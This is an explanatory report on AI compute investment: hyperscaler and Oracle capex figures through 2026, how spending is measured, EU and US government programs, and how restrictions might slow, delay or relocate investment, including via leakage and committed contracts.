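# Whether policy can slow the growth of AI compute investment

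## What companies spend on AI compute, and how it is measured

AI compute is the computing capacity used to train and run artificial intelligence systems. It consists of specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), the servers that hold them, the networks that link them, and the data centers that power and cool them. The companies that build data centers at the largest scale, chiefly Amazon, Alphabet (the parent of Google), Microsoft and Meta, are called hyperscalers. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, are younger companies, often financed by debt, that buy AI chips to rent them out.

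Both groups record most of what they spend on chips, servers, buildings and power equipment as capital expenditure (capex), the accounting term for spending on long-lived assets. Compute investment is the part of capex spent on AI compute and the buildings and power equipment it needs. The four hyperscalers' capex was about $416 billion in 2025. As of October 2026, their forecasts for that year totaled between $720 billion and $740 billion.

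Governments might slow this growth with restrictions on building, export controls on chips, taxes, or legal limits on how much compute anyone may own or use. A pause in AI development might also reduce the spending. Judging whether any of these works requires knowing how much companies spent and what they bought, but the published totals are less precise than they look. The companies define capex differently and do not disclose how much of it goes to AI. In July 2026, Microsoft's forecast for the year fell by about $15 billion even though the company had not changed its plans.

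### What a dollar of compute investment buys

Computing hardware makes up roughly two-thirds of the cost of an AI data center. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks these data centers through permits and satellite images, estimates a typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of power the servers draw in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. Of this, $30 billion pays for hardware and $14 billion for electrical and mechanical equipment, the building shell, construction labor and land.

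Figures from Foxconn, which assembles AI servers, imply nearly the same proportions. According to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*, the company estimates that a data center with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips would cost up to $47 billion per gigawatt, with up to 3,557 server racks at about $9.1 million each. The racks alone would then cost $32 billion, or 69% of the total. GPUs are the largest single item. Bernstein Research attributed about 39% of its estimate of $35 billion per gigawatt to them, according to a summary by Techflie (2025).

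The companies' own disclosures are consistent with this. Alphabet spent about 65% of its technical infrastructure investment in the third quarter of 2026 on servers and networking equipment and the other 35% on data centers, according to the earnings remarks in Fitzgerald (2026), *Follow the CAPEX*. Microsoft classifies its spending by how long the assets last. On its July earnings call, Microsoft (2026) said that roughly two-thirds of its capex in the second quarter had gone to short-lived assets, mainly GPUs and ordinary processors (CPUs). That share reached about three-quarters in the third quarter, up from half in the same quarter of the previous year, according to UDN's *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫* (2026).

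Lifespan matters because hardware loses its value within years, while buildings hold theirs for decades. Alphabet writes off servers and networking equipment over six years and its data centers over seven to 40 years. Microsoft now assumes its buildings last 25 years. Servers lose value quickly in part because better ones keep arriving. Microsoft said its Maia 200 chip delivers 30% more performance per dollar than the newest hardware already in its fleet, and an owner with limited power has good reason to replace older machines with newer ones. How fast AI chips lose their value is still uncertain. Foxconn expects yearly hardware depreciation to be six times an electricity bill of $1.3 billion, which implies that the racks last little more than four years, rather than the six Alphabet assumes for its servers.

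A separate cost model from Epoch AI shows how these lifespans affect the yearly cost of a data center with one gigawatt of computing equipment. The model converts each purchase price to an annual cost by multiplying it by a capital recovery factor, the constant yearly payment that repays one dollar of outlay, with the cost of capital, over the life of the asset. For a discount rate *r* and a life of *n* years, the factor is *r* / (1 − (1 + *r*)^−*n*). It is 0.24 for servers and networks and 0.13 for buildings, so a dollar spent on servers costs nearly twice as much per year as a dollar spent on buildings. The whole facility costs about $8.5 billion a year. That would rise to about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasted only three years and fall to about $7 billion if it lasted seven.

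Electricity costs little beside this, and it is not part of capex because it is a running cost. Epoch AI assumes a price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, equipment that runs at 71% of capacity on average, and 14% extra for cooling and losses, which together imply a bill of roughly $0.6 billion a year. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* puts the bill at $1.3 billion, based on a price of 15 cents and, by implication, equipment that runs at full load all year.

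Most of the money goes into chips, and a company must keep buying them to keep its stock of compute from shrinking. A policy that stopped chip purchases would begin to reduce that stock within a few years. If a policy stopped only new buildings, companies could still replace the chips in their existing data centers with better ones.

### Dollars, chips, gigawatts and operations

People who follow the buildout measure it in four ways, which can diverge. Capex in dollars is the easiest measure to find because listed companies publish it every quarter, but it mixes price with quantity. When memory prices rise, a company pays more for the same amount of compute. Microsoft told investors in July 2026 that its capex of $41 billion for the quarter included the effect of higher component prices. In October its finance chief, Amy Hood, named higher memory and storage costs among the reasons spending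 would rise again in the first half of 2027, UDN reported. Microsoft did not say how much higher prices added to its spending, so nobody outside the company can subtract that amount.

Counting chips avoids the problem of price, but chips differ greatly in speed, so analysts convert them into equivalents of one well-known model, Nvidia's H100. By this measure, Epoch AI estimated that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and the software and cloud company Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

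Announcements of new data centers usually give their capacity in gigawatts, but a gigawatt can refer to the power drawn by the GPUs alone, by whole servers, by all computing equipment including network switches, or by the entire facility including cooling and power losses. Epoch AI treats these as four nested categories. The cost per gigawatt depends on the category used, so for the same data center, Epoch AI's figure of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power becomes about $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power.

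Operations, the calculations that the hardware can perform each second, are the measure closest to what matters for AI, and they diverge most from the other measures. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* compares Huawei's CloudMatrix384 with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72. The Huawei system costs about $8 million and performs nearly twice as many operations per second, but it uses much more power. A 400-megawatt data center costs about $2.4 billion to build in China and $4 billion in the United States. Comparisons of the two countries therefore give different results in dollars, gigawatts and operations.

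The relationship between these measures also changes over time. Foxconn's estimate of the cost of a gigawatt for Nvidia's Vera Rubin generation is about a third higher than Bernstein's 2025 estimate for the GB200 generation. The two estimates may define a gigawatt differently, so the size of the increase is uncertain. A gigawatt of newer chips also performs more operations than a gigawatt of older ones, and software can increase output further. Microsoft said it had quadrupled the throughput of its Copilot assistant since the start of 2026 as part of getting more out of its existing infrastructure. A limit on gigawatts, such as a ban on new grid connections, could therefore hold that measure flat while the other three kept rising.

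### Spending from 2023 to the third quarter of 2026

The table gives capex for the four largest spenders in billions of dollars, by calendar year. The 2025 figures come from Charles Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective* on Platformonomics, and most of the 2026 figures come from his October tally. The figures for Amazon, Microsoft and Meta include finance leases, which are long leases that accountants treat much like purchases.

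| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Jan–Sep 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 48 | 84 | 134.7 | about 180 | 78.7 |
| Alphabet | 32 | 53 | 91.5 | 132.0 | 51.4 |
| Microsoft | 41 | 76 | 118.0 | 118.1 | 45.2 |
| Meta | 28 | 39 | 72.2 | 85.8 | 34.9 |
| Total | about 150 | 251 | 416 | over 515 | over 210 |

The company figures for 2024 and 2023 follow from the growth rates Platformonomics reports, except for Amazon's 2023 figure, which comes from J.P. Morgan data in Voronoi's *AI Hyperscaler Spending is Surging* (2025). The J.P. Morgan data put Amazon's 2024 spending at $75 billion, compared with $84 billion here, so the 2023 figure is probably somewhat low. Amazon's nine-month sum for 2026 is the total minus the other three companies' sums.

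Spending by the four companies grew by 66% in 2025, and in the third quarter of 2026 it was 84% higher than a year earlier. Filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission support the trend. Epoch AI extracted cash spending and new finance leases from the filings of these four companies and Oracle, and found growth of 72% a year between the second quarter of 2023 and the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 66% to 78%. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* puts the five companies' total for 2025 at nearly half a trillion dollars, which roughly matches the $416 billion in the table plus Oracle's $35 billion.

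Other published totals for 2025 are near $410 billion, but similar totals can hide large differences in the figures for individual companies. Compare the Cloud's *Oracle leads hyperscaler CapEx surge with 431% infrastructure spend growth since 2022* reports about $411 billion from a dataset that appears to include Oracle but gives Microsoft only $83.1 billion. Platformonomics gives Microsoft $118 billion, about two-fifths more. Finance leases explain about $29 billion of that gap. Much of the rest is probably equipment that Microsoft had received but not yet paid for, which Microsoft's own definition of capex includes.

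The figures below, again in billions of dollars and as Fitzgerald recorded them, show how guidance (what a company publicly says it expects to spend) changed during 2026.

| Expected capex for 2026 | In January | In July | In October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 140 or more (Fitzgerald's estimate) | 175 | 170 |
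| Total | 640 or more | 720–745 | 720–740 |

The $80–100 billion rise since January overstates how much the companies increased their spending plans. Microsoft had given no calendar-year figure in January, and Fitzgerald's $140 billion placeholder for it accounts for $30 billion of the difference. The other three companies raised their combined guidance by $50–60 billion, or about a tenth.

Company guidance also uses different definitions from the spending table. Amazon's guidance of $220 billion refers to cash capex, while Fitzgerald's count of actual spending adds finance leases. Subtracting that count from the guidance would leave Amazon about $40 billion for the last quarter of 2026, half of what it spent in the third, and nothing in its public statements points to such a drop. *Over $700 Billion for 2026* (2026) notes that Meta's guidance includes the principal it repays on finance leases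 but not the full value of new ones.

Microsoft's $170 billion is for calendar 2026, but the company's fiscal year runs from July to June, and press reports have attached the figure to three different periods. On the July call, Hood gave an earlier figure of $175 billion, expressly for calendar 2026. In October she said that spending of more than $50 billion in the final quarter of 2026 would bring the year's total to $170 billion, according to The Straits Times' *Microsoft beats expectations fuelled by Azure cloud business* (2026). This is consistent with UDN's *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出* (2026), which puts Microsoft's spending from January to September at $118.1 billion, leaving about $52 billion for the final quarter. UDN's other article assigns the $170 billion to fiscal 2027 in one passage and to calendar 2027 in another. The fiscal 2027 reading cannot be right, because the first two quarters of that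 year already come to more than $95 billion and Hood expects the next two to be higher.

Microsoft cut this forecast twice, for different reasons, and neither cut came from a decision to build less. The first, in July, lowered it from about $190 billion to $175 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *MSFT Stock Soars After Results* (2026). Microsoft had extended the assumed life of its buildings from 15 to 25 years. Under accounting rules, this turns many of its future data center leases from finance leases, which count as capex, into operating leases, which do not. Without that change, the four companies' October guidance would be about $15 billion higher. The second cut, of $5 billion, followed late deliveries from outside suppliers of computing capacity, according to Mint's *Strategic shift or temporary delay?* (2026). If a new restriction on data centers had taken effect in July, someone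 watching only the headline number could have credited it with an 8% fall in Microsoft's investment.

### Oracle, the neoclouds and the Chinese companies

Oracle is the largest spender after the four for which a comparable series exists. Its capex rose from $6.7 billion in 2022 to $35.5 billion in 2025, or 58% of that year's revenue, according to Compare the Cloud. The company plans to add 7 gigawatts of data center capacity over the next few years and to pass 10 gigawatts in total by the end of its fiscal year 2028, in May 2028. At Epoch AI's figure of about $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power, the added capacity would cost about $210 billion, though landlords and customers may pay part of it.

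Cloud revenue gives a first indication of the size of the remaining companies. The market research firm Synergy valued cloud infrastructure services at $167.7 billion for the third quarter of 2026 (TelecomTV, *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3*, 2026). It named Oracle, CoreWeave, Crusoe, Nebius, Fluidstack, Together AI and Nscale as the fastest-growing second-tier providers. SpaceX, which has absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI, began selling cloud services in 2026 and already holds about 3% of the market. The Chinese companies Baidu, Tencent, Huawei, China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom each hold about 1%.

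Revenue is a poor measure of investment, however. Meta spends about $35 billion a quarter but has no share of this market because it sells no cloud capacity. Chinese internet companies also build much of their compute for their own products. Epoch AI's chip count is a better guide because it covers Huawei's chips as well as American ones. By that count, owners other than the five largest American ones held 29% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. They include neoclouds, AI developers, Chinese companies and governments. This group is too large to ignore when asking whether restricting the hyperscalers would lower the total or only move it elsewhere.

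### What the totals leave out and count twice

Operating leases are the largest known omission from capex figures. When a company rents a data center under an operating lease, the rent is recorded as a running cost, not as capex. Epoch AI leaves these leases out of its series because it lacks detailed data, and says that this understates the companies' investment in capacity. Meta has also placed projects in separate entities. Fitzgerald describes data centers under construction in Louisiana and Texas, with an expected cost of $41 billion, that Meta owns 20% of and will rent starting in 2028 and 2029. Most of that sum will never appear as Meta's capex, even though the data centers are being built for Meta.

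Rented chips create the opposite error, because adding the neoclouds' capex to the hyperscalers' counts some chips twice. When a neocloud buys GPUs, the purchase is part of its own capex, and if Microsoft then takes the capacity under a finance lease, the same machines also enter Microsoft's capex. The October revision shows that this happens on a scale of billions, because late delivery by outside providers of GPU capacity lowered Microsoft's own figure. Alphabet also sells its own AI chips, called TPUs. It records the systems it plans to sell as inventory rather than capex, so they become capital spending only in the buyers' accounts.

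Some of the money has nothing to do with AI. Amazon's capex also pays for warehouses, trucks and a satellite constellation. Its cloud division, Amazon Web Services, accounted for $96.5 billion of the $134.7 billion in 2025, leaving about $38 billion for the rest of the company. Data centers also run search, video, e-mail and ordinary business software. Synergy attributes about a third of cloud infrastructure revenue to AI-specific services, but that share is a poor guide to new investment, much more of which goes to AI. Epoch AI concludes from the companies' earnings calls that AI drives the growth in capex, but says the exact portion is unknown. The rise in capex since 2023 is therefore better evidence of AI spending than the total in any one year.

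National accounts offer a partial check because they record what gets built in a country, regardless of who owns or leases it. Panday and Gruenwald, economists at S&P Global, explain that the US accounts put the spending under three headings: construction of data centers and related power supply, equipment such as servers and cooling systems, and software. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that data centers, hardware and networking together made up 1.4% of US gross domestic product in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7% earlier. However, these accounts cover only one country and do not isolate AI any better than company reports do.

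### What the companies have said about 2027

None of the four companies had published a figure for 2027 by the end of October 2026, but Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft had all said that spending would rise. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" than in 2026. According to NDTV Profit's *Microsoft's Surging Cloud Sales Show AI Spending Paying Off* (2026), Hood said Microsoft's capex will increase in the first quarters of calendar 2027. Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend a combined trillion dollars that year.

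Press reports of a company's planned spending can go further than its own statements. UDN reported that Alphabet expects to spend more than $300 billion in 2027, about 50% more than in 2026. That figure may prove right, but it is not yet guidance, because in the remarks UDN quoted, finance chief Anat Ashkenazi promised only a significant increase, with details to follow alongside the fourth-quarter results.

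Only Oracle has indicated an end to the rise in spending. It expects its capex to peak in fiscal 2027 and 2028 and fall in fiscal 2029, after which it intends to pay for growth from its own funds.

Companies can revise such statements quickly, in either direction. In late 2024 Microsoft slowed construction, gave up leases on gigawatts of capacity and told investors that capex growth would ease, then reversed that guidance a quarter later, according to Platformonomics. Hood argued in July 2026 that the company could slow down again if demand weakened, because GPUs and CPUs make up most of the cost and have fairly short lead times, and Microsoft can shift the timing of much of its construction. Alphabet has committed itself more firmly. At the end of September 2026 it had $924 billion in future purchase commitments and another $152 billion in leases not yet begun and other obligations. These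 run over several years and cover energy and inventory as well as infrastructure, so they are not a forecast of capex. But a new policy would take effect after Alphabet had already signed for more than five times its expected spending in 2026.

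## What governments spend, and how they encourage building

Governments pay for only a small part of the world's AI compute. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, estimated that companies and governments would together spend almost $1 trillion on data centers in 2026. The biggest US technology companies accounted for about $670 billion of this. The remaining $330 billion or so covers neoclouds, Chinese internet companies and other private builders, as well as every public program, including those of Britain, Japan, South Korea, India, China and the Gulf states. The public share is therefore well under a third, though its exact size is unclear because the estimate combines public and private spending.

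Public and private money also overlap. Gulf states offer developers capital as well as energy, partly through sovereign wealth funds, which invest a state's savings. When such a fund buys a stake in a data center company, the company records the chips it buys with that money as its own capex. Adding the fund's investment to the company's spending would count the same money twice.

### What the European Union has offered and what it has paid

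The European Union's program shows that an announcement can come long before the money. The smaller part of the program is already under way. It consists of 19 AI factories, public computing centers for researchers and companies. Some are running and others are still under construction, according to Diário de Notícias' *Comissão "lamenta" atraso nas "gigafábricas" de IA, mas entende*. EuroHPC, the EU body in charge of them, also has supercomputers, including JUPITER in Germany, which ranks among the world's ten most powerful, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026).

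The larger part is a plan for up to seven "gigafactories", which the European Commission first presented in February 2025 and opened to bids on July 30, 2026. The Commission envisages more than €30 billion in investment and expects at least €20 billion of it to come from private investors. The EU and its member states offer up to €10 billion ($11.4 billion at the rate in Associated Press' *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026)). The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost* breaks down the EU's half.

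| | Sites | EU money per site, phase one | EU money per site, phase two | Most the EU would pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium sites | up to 4 | €100 million | €400 million | €2 billion |
| Large sites | up to 3 | €200 million | €800 million | €3 billion |

Member states match these sums, which brings the total to €10 billion. The first phase includes only €1 billion of EU money. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) reports that the €30 billion plan rests on a commitment of only about €1 billion, which is probably this first-phase money. Most of the public money is due to come from the EU's next long-term budget, which starts in 2028, according to *KI-Gigafabriken* (Mittelstand Cafe, 2026).

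By early December 2026 no gigafactory had received any of this money because the EU had not yet chosen any, though it had once hoped to select the winners by the end of 2025. In November 2026 EuroHPC moved the deadline for bids from November 12 to December 3 for large sites and to February 4, 2027 for medium ones. Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, called the delay "very regrettable" and said member states had asked for more time to arrange financing and contracts, as ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026) reports. EuroHPC has since extended the deadline for large sites to December 30, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*.

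Corporate spending is far larger than even the full offer. The four hyperscalers spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $2.3 billion a day. At that rate, they would spend the entire €10 billion in five days. If private investors add their €20 billion, the whole program will cost roughly what Meta alone spent that quarter.

Europe is also building later than the United States. Germany's research ministry expects each gigafactory to hold more than 100,000 AI processors. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, was already running an estimated 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips in December 2025. The European gigafactories will probably reach that size in 2028 or later, because the winning bidders are to sign contracts in 2027 and have up to 18 months to begin operating.

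### Raising private investment without paying for it

Subsidies have to be very large to make much difference to a data center, because chips account for most of its cost and sell for similar prices everywhere. Opening quickly matters more. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modeled the value of a 100-megawatt AI data center in ten countries over a twelve-year life. In the United States, the center is worth roughly $10 billion to its owner. Opening a year late would reduce that value by $543 million, compared with $441 million if electricity prices doubled and $338 million if the center lost typical state tax breaks.

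At full capacity the center would bring in nearly $200 million a month. A year's delay costs less than three months' revenue because the income still arrives, though it is worth less for coming later. A 5.5% loss may not stop a profitable project, but it can change where a company builds. In the model, a one-year delay moves the United States from the top two countries to fifth place, behind the United Arab Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. Phillips-Robins and colleagues call their conclusions tentative because companies keep much of the relevant data private.

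If they are right, a government can attract a lot of investment cheaply by shortening the wait for permits and power. It can also promise to be a customer. The EU will spend its gigafactory money on computing time, which assures private investors of some income before they build. Governments can also use trade diplomacy to secure hardware. Following a trade deal with the United States, the Commission signed letters of intent with the American chip companies AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to help them supply European bidders.

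The US government combined several of these tools in Piketon, Ohio. In March 2026 it announced a 10-gigawatt data center on the site of a closed uranium enrichment plant, with up to 10 gigawatts of new power generation. The Associated Press' *Trump officials announce 10-gigawatt data center, gas plants* (2026) reports that Japan is to provide $33.3 billion for the gas-fired part under its trade agreement with the United States. That sum is about three times what the EU and its members offer for all seven gigafactories. Yet WCPO's *Federal officials tout $33B energy investment, massive data center in Southern Ohio* reports that Tim Walsh, an assistant energy secretary, said the project involves no public dollars. The US government is contributing land, a trade deal and help with permits.

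### The US permitting order of July 2025

President Trump made faster permits a general policy on July 23, 2025, when he signed Executive Order 14318 (Federal Register, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, 2025). The order covers AI data centers that need more than 100 megawatts of new power, along with the power lines, turbines, chips and other equipment they depend on. A project qualifies if its sponsor commits at least $500 million, it adds more than 100 megawatts of demand, it protects national security, or one of four cabinet secretaries designates it.

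The order mainly targets environmental review. Under the National Environmental Policy Act, federal agencies must study the effects of major federal actions, such as granting certain permits or funds. A categorical exclusion exempts a class of actions that normally do little harm. Trump told agencies to find existing exclusions that could help data centers and to work on new ones. He also established a presumption that federal aid covering less than half of a project's cost does not trigger a review.

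Other parts deal with specific permits. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was to rewrite its rules on air, water and toxic substances to speed up qualifying projects. Agencies were to assess the effects on wildlife of ten years of common construction work together, instead of project by project. Data centers could also qualify for FAST-41, a 2015 program that gives large projects a public timetable for all their federal permits. The Departments of Energy, the Interior and Defense were to offer land. Trump also asked the Commerce Department to support projects with loans, grants, tax incentives or purchase agreements, but he named no amount, and the money depends on what Congress appropriates.

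Most of this only directed agencies to start work. Mondaq's *Environmental Permitting For AI Data Centers* lists what they had done by May 2026. The Energy Department had selected four sites, and the Air Force had invited bids to lease about 3,100 acres. The EPA had issued guidance on reusing polluted land and had proposed letting developers begin construction before they have an air permit. The Army Corps of Engineers, which regulates building in wetlands and streams, made data centers eligible for its streamlined permits in January, according to *Army Corps to offer streamlined water permits for data centers* (Willson, 2026). The law firm Sidley called the Corps' changes "modest" in *U.S. Army Corps of Engineers Finalizes 2026 Nationwide Permit Reissuance and Modifications* (2026).

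The federal government can speed up only the permits it controls, which do not include the most important ones. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Center Energy Infrastructure* (2025) explains that state and local authorities decide where most data centers may go, and that no single federal requirement applies to all of them. A developer who builds on private land, away from wetlands and protected species, may gain little from the order. Federal rules matter more for the power plants, gas pipelines and transmission lines that serve a data center.

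Three projects show how hard it is to find an effect so far. The first data center to enter FAST-41 was an expansion of a campus near Richmond, Virginia, that already had four working buildings. It joined in April 2026, and its owner, QTS, expects to start construction on two more buildings by January 2028, according to the Permitting Council (2026), which runs the program. FAST-41 coordinates the agencies involved but doesn't change the permit requirements. Broadband Breakfast's *First Data Center Project Enters Federal 'FAST' Permitting Program* (2026) notes that the program is meant to speed up approvals, but showing that the Richmond buildings will open any sooner would require a comparison with similar data centers outside it.

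Piketon entered the program in June 2026 (Permitting Council, *PORTS Technology Campus is Latest to Gain FAST-41 Coverage*, 2026), and the partners expect to open it in phases from 2028. But as of late November, the county had agreed only to a non-binding term sheet, and its lawyer told residents that "nothing has been decided" (Tackett, *Pike County Residents Pack Waverly Meeting Over Data Center Term Sheet*, 2026). A state board has scheduled a December 10 public hearing on a 1.77-gigawatt gas plant for the site but has not yet ruled on it (O'Connell, *Pike County Power Plant for Data Center Gets Dec. 10 Hearing*). Federal officials cannot use FAST-41 to change the county's timetable or the state board's.

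The Army Corps granted the third project, in Adams County, Ohio, a streamlined water permit on February 18, 2026, while opponents were still collecting signatures against it, according to WCPO's *Adams County data center gets federal permit*. The developer got the permit under the old version, because the Corps' revised permits took effect only on March 15. The revision therefore cannot explain the speed, and the project is not evidence that the order worked.

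None of the three is a data center that a company built, or finished sooner, because of the order. But it is too soon to call the order a failure. By the Carnegie estimate, US projects take about 24 months from approval to first operation, so even one approved the day Trump signed the order would open around July 2027.

Congress has since passed a permitting law that goes further than an executive order can. The law, which Trump signed on December 3, 2026, shortens the time for environmental challenges, limits who can sue and makes it harder for courts to block construction, according to Associated Press' *Trump signs bill to speed up permitting for energy projects* (2026). Officials who support the law say it could lead to $1.5 trillion in energy investment, but growth under other policies has not matched the White House's earlier estimates.

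### National rivalry as a reason to build

Governments want more compute partly because they regard it as a source of national power. Trump wrote in his 2025 order that he wanted to "vault the United States further into the lead". Energy Secretary Chris Wright promoted Piketon as a way to win "the AI race". Virkkunen called access to gigafactory-scale computing power "a strategic necessity for Europe", as ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories* reports.

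Many people conclude from this that such governments will never restrain investment. If the countries with the most compute shape how the world uses AI, a country that limits its own compute loses influence to those that don't. Phillips-Robins and colleagues add that authoritarian states could use a lead for repression and military dominance, and would be more likely to hide dangerous failures. On this view, a government that worries about AI has more reason to keep building, because holding back would give the lead to a less careful rival.

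Singapore, Ireland and the Netherlands all promoted data centers and later restricted new ones because of their demands on electricity or land. These cases show that governments can change course. But the first restrictions came before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so they are not evidence that governments will do so during an AI race.

Most recent US state laws on data centers set conditions on how the centers operate or what they pay, and leave companies free to build more. Texas is one of the easiest states to build in, yet a 2025 law requires its data centers to help reduce demand when power is short and to be the first to lose supply. Oregon put large data centers in a separate electricity rate class the same year. In 2026, legislators in more than 30 states filed over 300 bills on data centers, and more than ten states considered a moratorium. Maine's legislature passed one, but the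 governor vetoed it.

These states acted even though the president wants the country to outbuild China. Their voters face higher electricity bills and greater demands on local water and land, while any gain in national power is spread across the whole country. The federal government has faced the same pressure. Under the December law, which Trump presented as a way to compete with China, new data centers must have plans to pay for the extra electricity demand they cause or build their own power supply.

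Europe departs from the argument in another way. Its leaders believe in the race and describe compute as a necessity, but national governments have repeatedly needed more time to find the money.

The argument is stronger when applied to a limit on a country's total compute. In none of these cases did a national government that treated AI compute as a source of power cap its own supply. But a country's position relative to its rivals is what matters in a race. Phillips-Robins and colleagues themselves want democracies to stay ahead, and say this does not require the buildout as a whole to go faster. A government with that aim could accept a limit that held its rivals back equally. It also has a motive to restrict its rivals' compute while expanding its own, as the United States does by limiting sales of advanced chips to China.

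## What it would mean to slow the growth of investment

A government that restricts AI compute may change how fast spending grows, how high it is, when it happens, where it happens, or how much compute it buys. People call all five "slowing", but a policy can cause one without the others. If a state bans data centers and every developer builds in a neighboring state, spending in the first state collapses but national spending does not change.

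### Five outcomes with one name

Suppose companies spend $730 billion a year on compute, the middle of the range the four hyperscalers forecast for 2026. The table shows their later spending, in billions of dollars a year, on four paths. The growth rates are illustrative, not forecasts.

| Path | Now | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% growth | 730 | 1,168 | 1,869 | 2,990 | 4,784 |
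| 30% growth | 730 | 949 | 1,234 | 1,604 | 2,085 |
| One-year freeze, then 60% growth | 730 | 730 | 1,168 | 1,869 | 2,990 |
| 60% growth, but always a fifth lower | 730 | 934 | 1,495 | 2,392 | 3,827 |

Slower growth delays spending by an amount that increases over time. If spending grows 60% a year, it reaches about $1,870 billion after two years. At 30% a year, it reaches only about $1,230 billion by then and needs about 3.6 years to reach $1,870 billion, a lag of 1.6 years. The slower path would take about seven years to reach the level that the faster path reaches in four, a lag of about three years.

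If spending is frozen for a year and then returns to 60% growth, it reaches every later level exactly one year late. After two years, spending would be about $1,170 billion, which is lower than under the lower growth rate, but after three years it would be higher. Compute would still grow during the freeze, because companies would buy $730 billion worth of chips, buildings and power equipment that year.

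A policy might also lower the level of spending without affecting its growth rate. While growth is fast, such a cut is hard to distinguish from a delay. If spending grows at a rate *g* and a policy removes a share *s* of it, spending falls behind its old path by ln(1/(1 − *s*)) / ln(1 + *g*) years. A 20% cut sets spending back by less than six months at 60% growth, and by about ten months at 30%. The difference appears only when growth ends. If spending were going to level off at $3 trillion a year, a delay would postpone reaching that level, while a permanent 20% cut would hold spending at $2.4 trillion.

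Relocation changes where companies invest, not the total. Higher compute prices are the outcome most likely to go unnoticed in capex figures. If a policy raises the price of compute by 25% and companies still spend $730 billion, they get 20% less compute, so the growth of compute slows even though the growth of investment does not.

### Counterfactual, binding constraint and leakage

A policy slows investment if companies spend less than they would have without it. Suppose spending rises from $730 billion to $1,000 billion in the year after a new law. If spending would have reached $1,168 billion without the law, the law reduced it by 14%, even though spending rose by more than a third. If spending would have reached only $950 billion, the law did not slow it. Nobody can observe what companies would have spent without the law, so analysts have to estimate this counterfactual, usually from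 forecasts.

Whether a policy has any effect also depends on the binding constraint, the limit that companies reach first. A developer with permits for ten data centers, chips for eight and power for six will build six. If the government withdraws two permits, the developer will still build six; if it withdraws five, the developer will build five. The binding constraint can change. In October 2026, CNA's *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens* described continuing shortages of both advanced chips and data center power across the industry. A restriction on something else might have no effect until those shortages eased.

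Leakage is the share of restricted investment that reappears in another place, form or company. Suppose a rule leads the hyperscalers to cut their chip purchases by $10 billion, and neoclouds respond by buying $7 billion more chips and renting them out. Leakage is 70%, and the rule has reduced total investment by $3 billion. The same arithmetic applies when US states turn data centers away.

Leakage depends partly on whether chips or buyers are scarce. When chip factories cannot meet demand, another buyer will probably take any chips that a restricted company gives up, and total sales will hardly change. If buyers are scarce, the chips may go unsold and the factories may make fewer of them.

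### Committed spending and Alphabet's contracts

Committed spending is money already tied to contracts, leases or construction under way, so a new policy can hardly change it. A company that has signed a ten-year lease on a data center owes the rent even if the government bans new data centers the following month.

Alphabet, for example, has $924 billion in purchase commitments and $152 billion in leases and other obligations. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that $130.5 billion of the $152 billion is for data center and energy leases that have not yet started. Alphabet has also promised up to $98.5 billion that it would owe only under certain conditions. El Espectador's *Alphabet alerta sobre riesgos de la IA mientras aumentan sus compromisos financieros* explains that this covers other companies' data center rents, their purchases of power equipment, and AI chips that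 customers may return.

How much of this Alphabet could cancel depends on the type of contract. The amounts below are as of the end of September, and the terms are from Alphabet's filing for the previous quarter (Alphabet, 2026).

| Obligation | Amount | Way out |
|---|---|---|
| Supply agreements and purchase orders for equipment and components | Probably most of the $924.4 billion | No cancellation price disclosed |
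| Energy contracts | Part of the $924.4 billion | Pay for a minimum quantity regardless, or pay a "substantive" termination fee |
| Leases not yet started | $130.5 billion | None during fixed terms of one to 26 years |
| Guarantees and similar promises | Up to $98.5 billion | For some, a termination payment under specific conditions or after a set period |

The leases are the firmest of these commitments. Alphabet will owe the rent whether or not it fills the buildings with chips, unless the landlords agree to release it. The supply agreements matter more because they are larger. They reserve future production of equipment and components, and Alphabet expects to fulfill them generally by 2030. It describes the amounts as fixed or guaranteed but doesn't say what cancelling them would cost, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the $924 billion a new policy could still stop.

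The price of cancelling would probably depend on whether the supplier could find another buyer. During a shortage, it could let Alphabet cancel for a small fee and sell the same production to someone else, and total investment would not fall. If a policy reduced every company's demand at once, the supplier would have no other buyer and more reason to insist on payment. A law that made the purchases illegal might release Alphabet from some contracts, depending on their terms.

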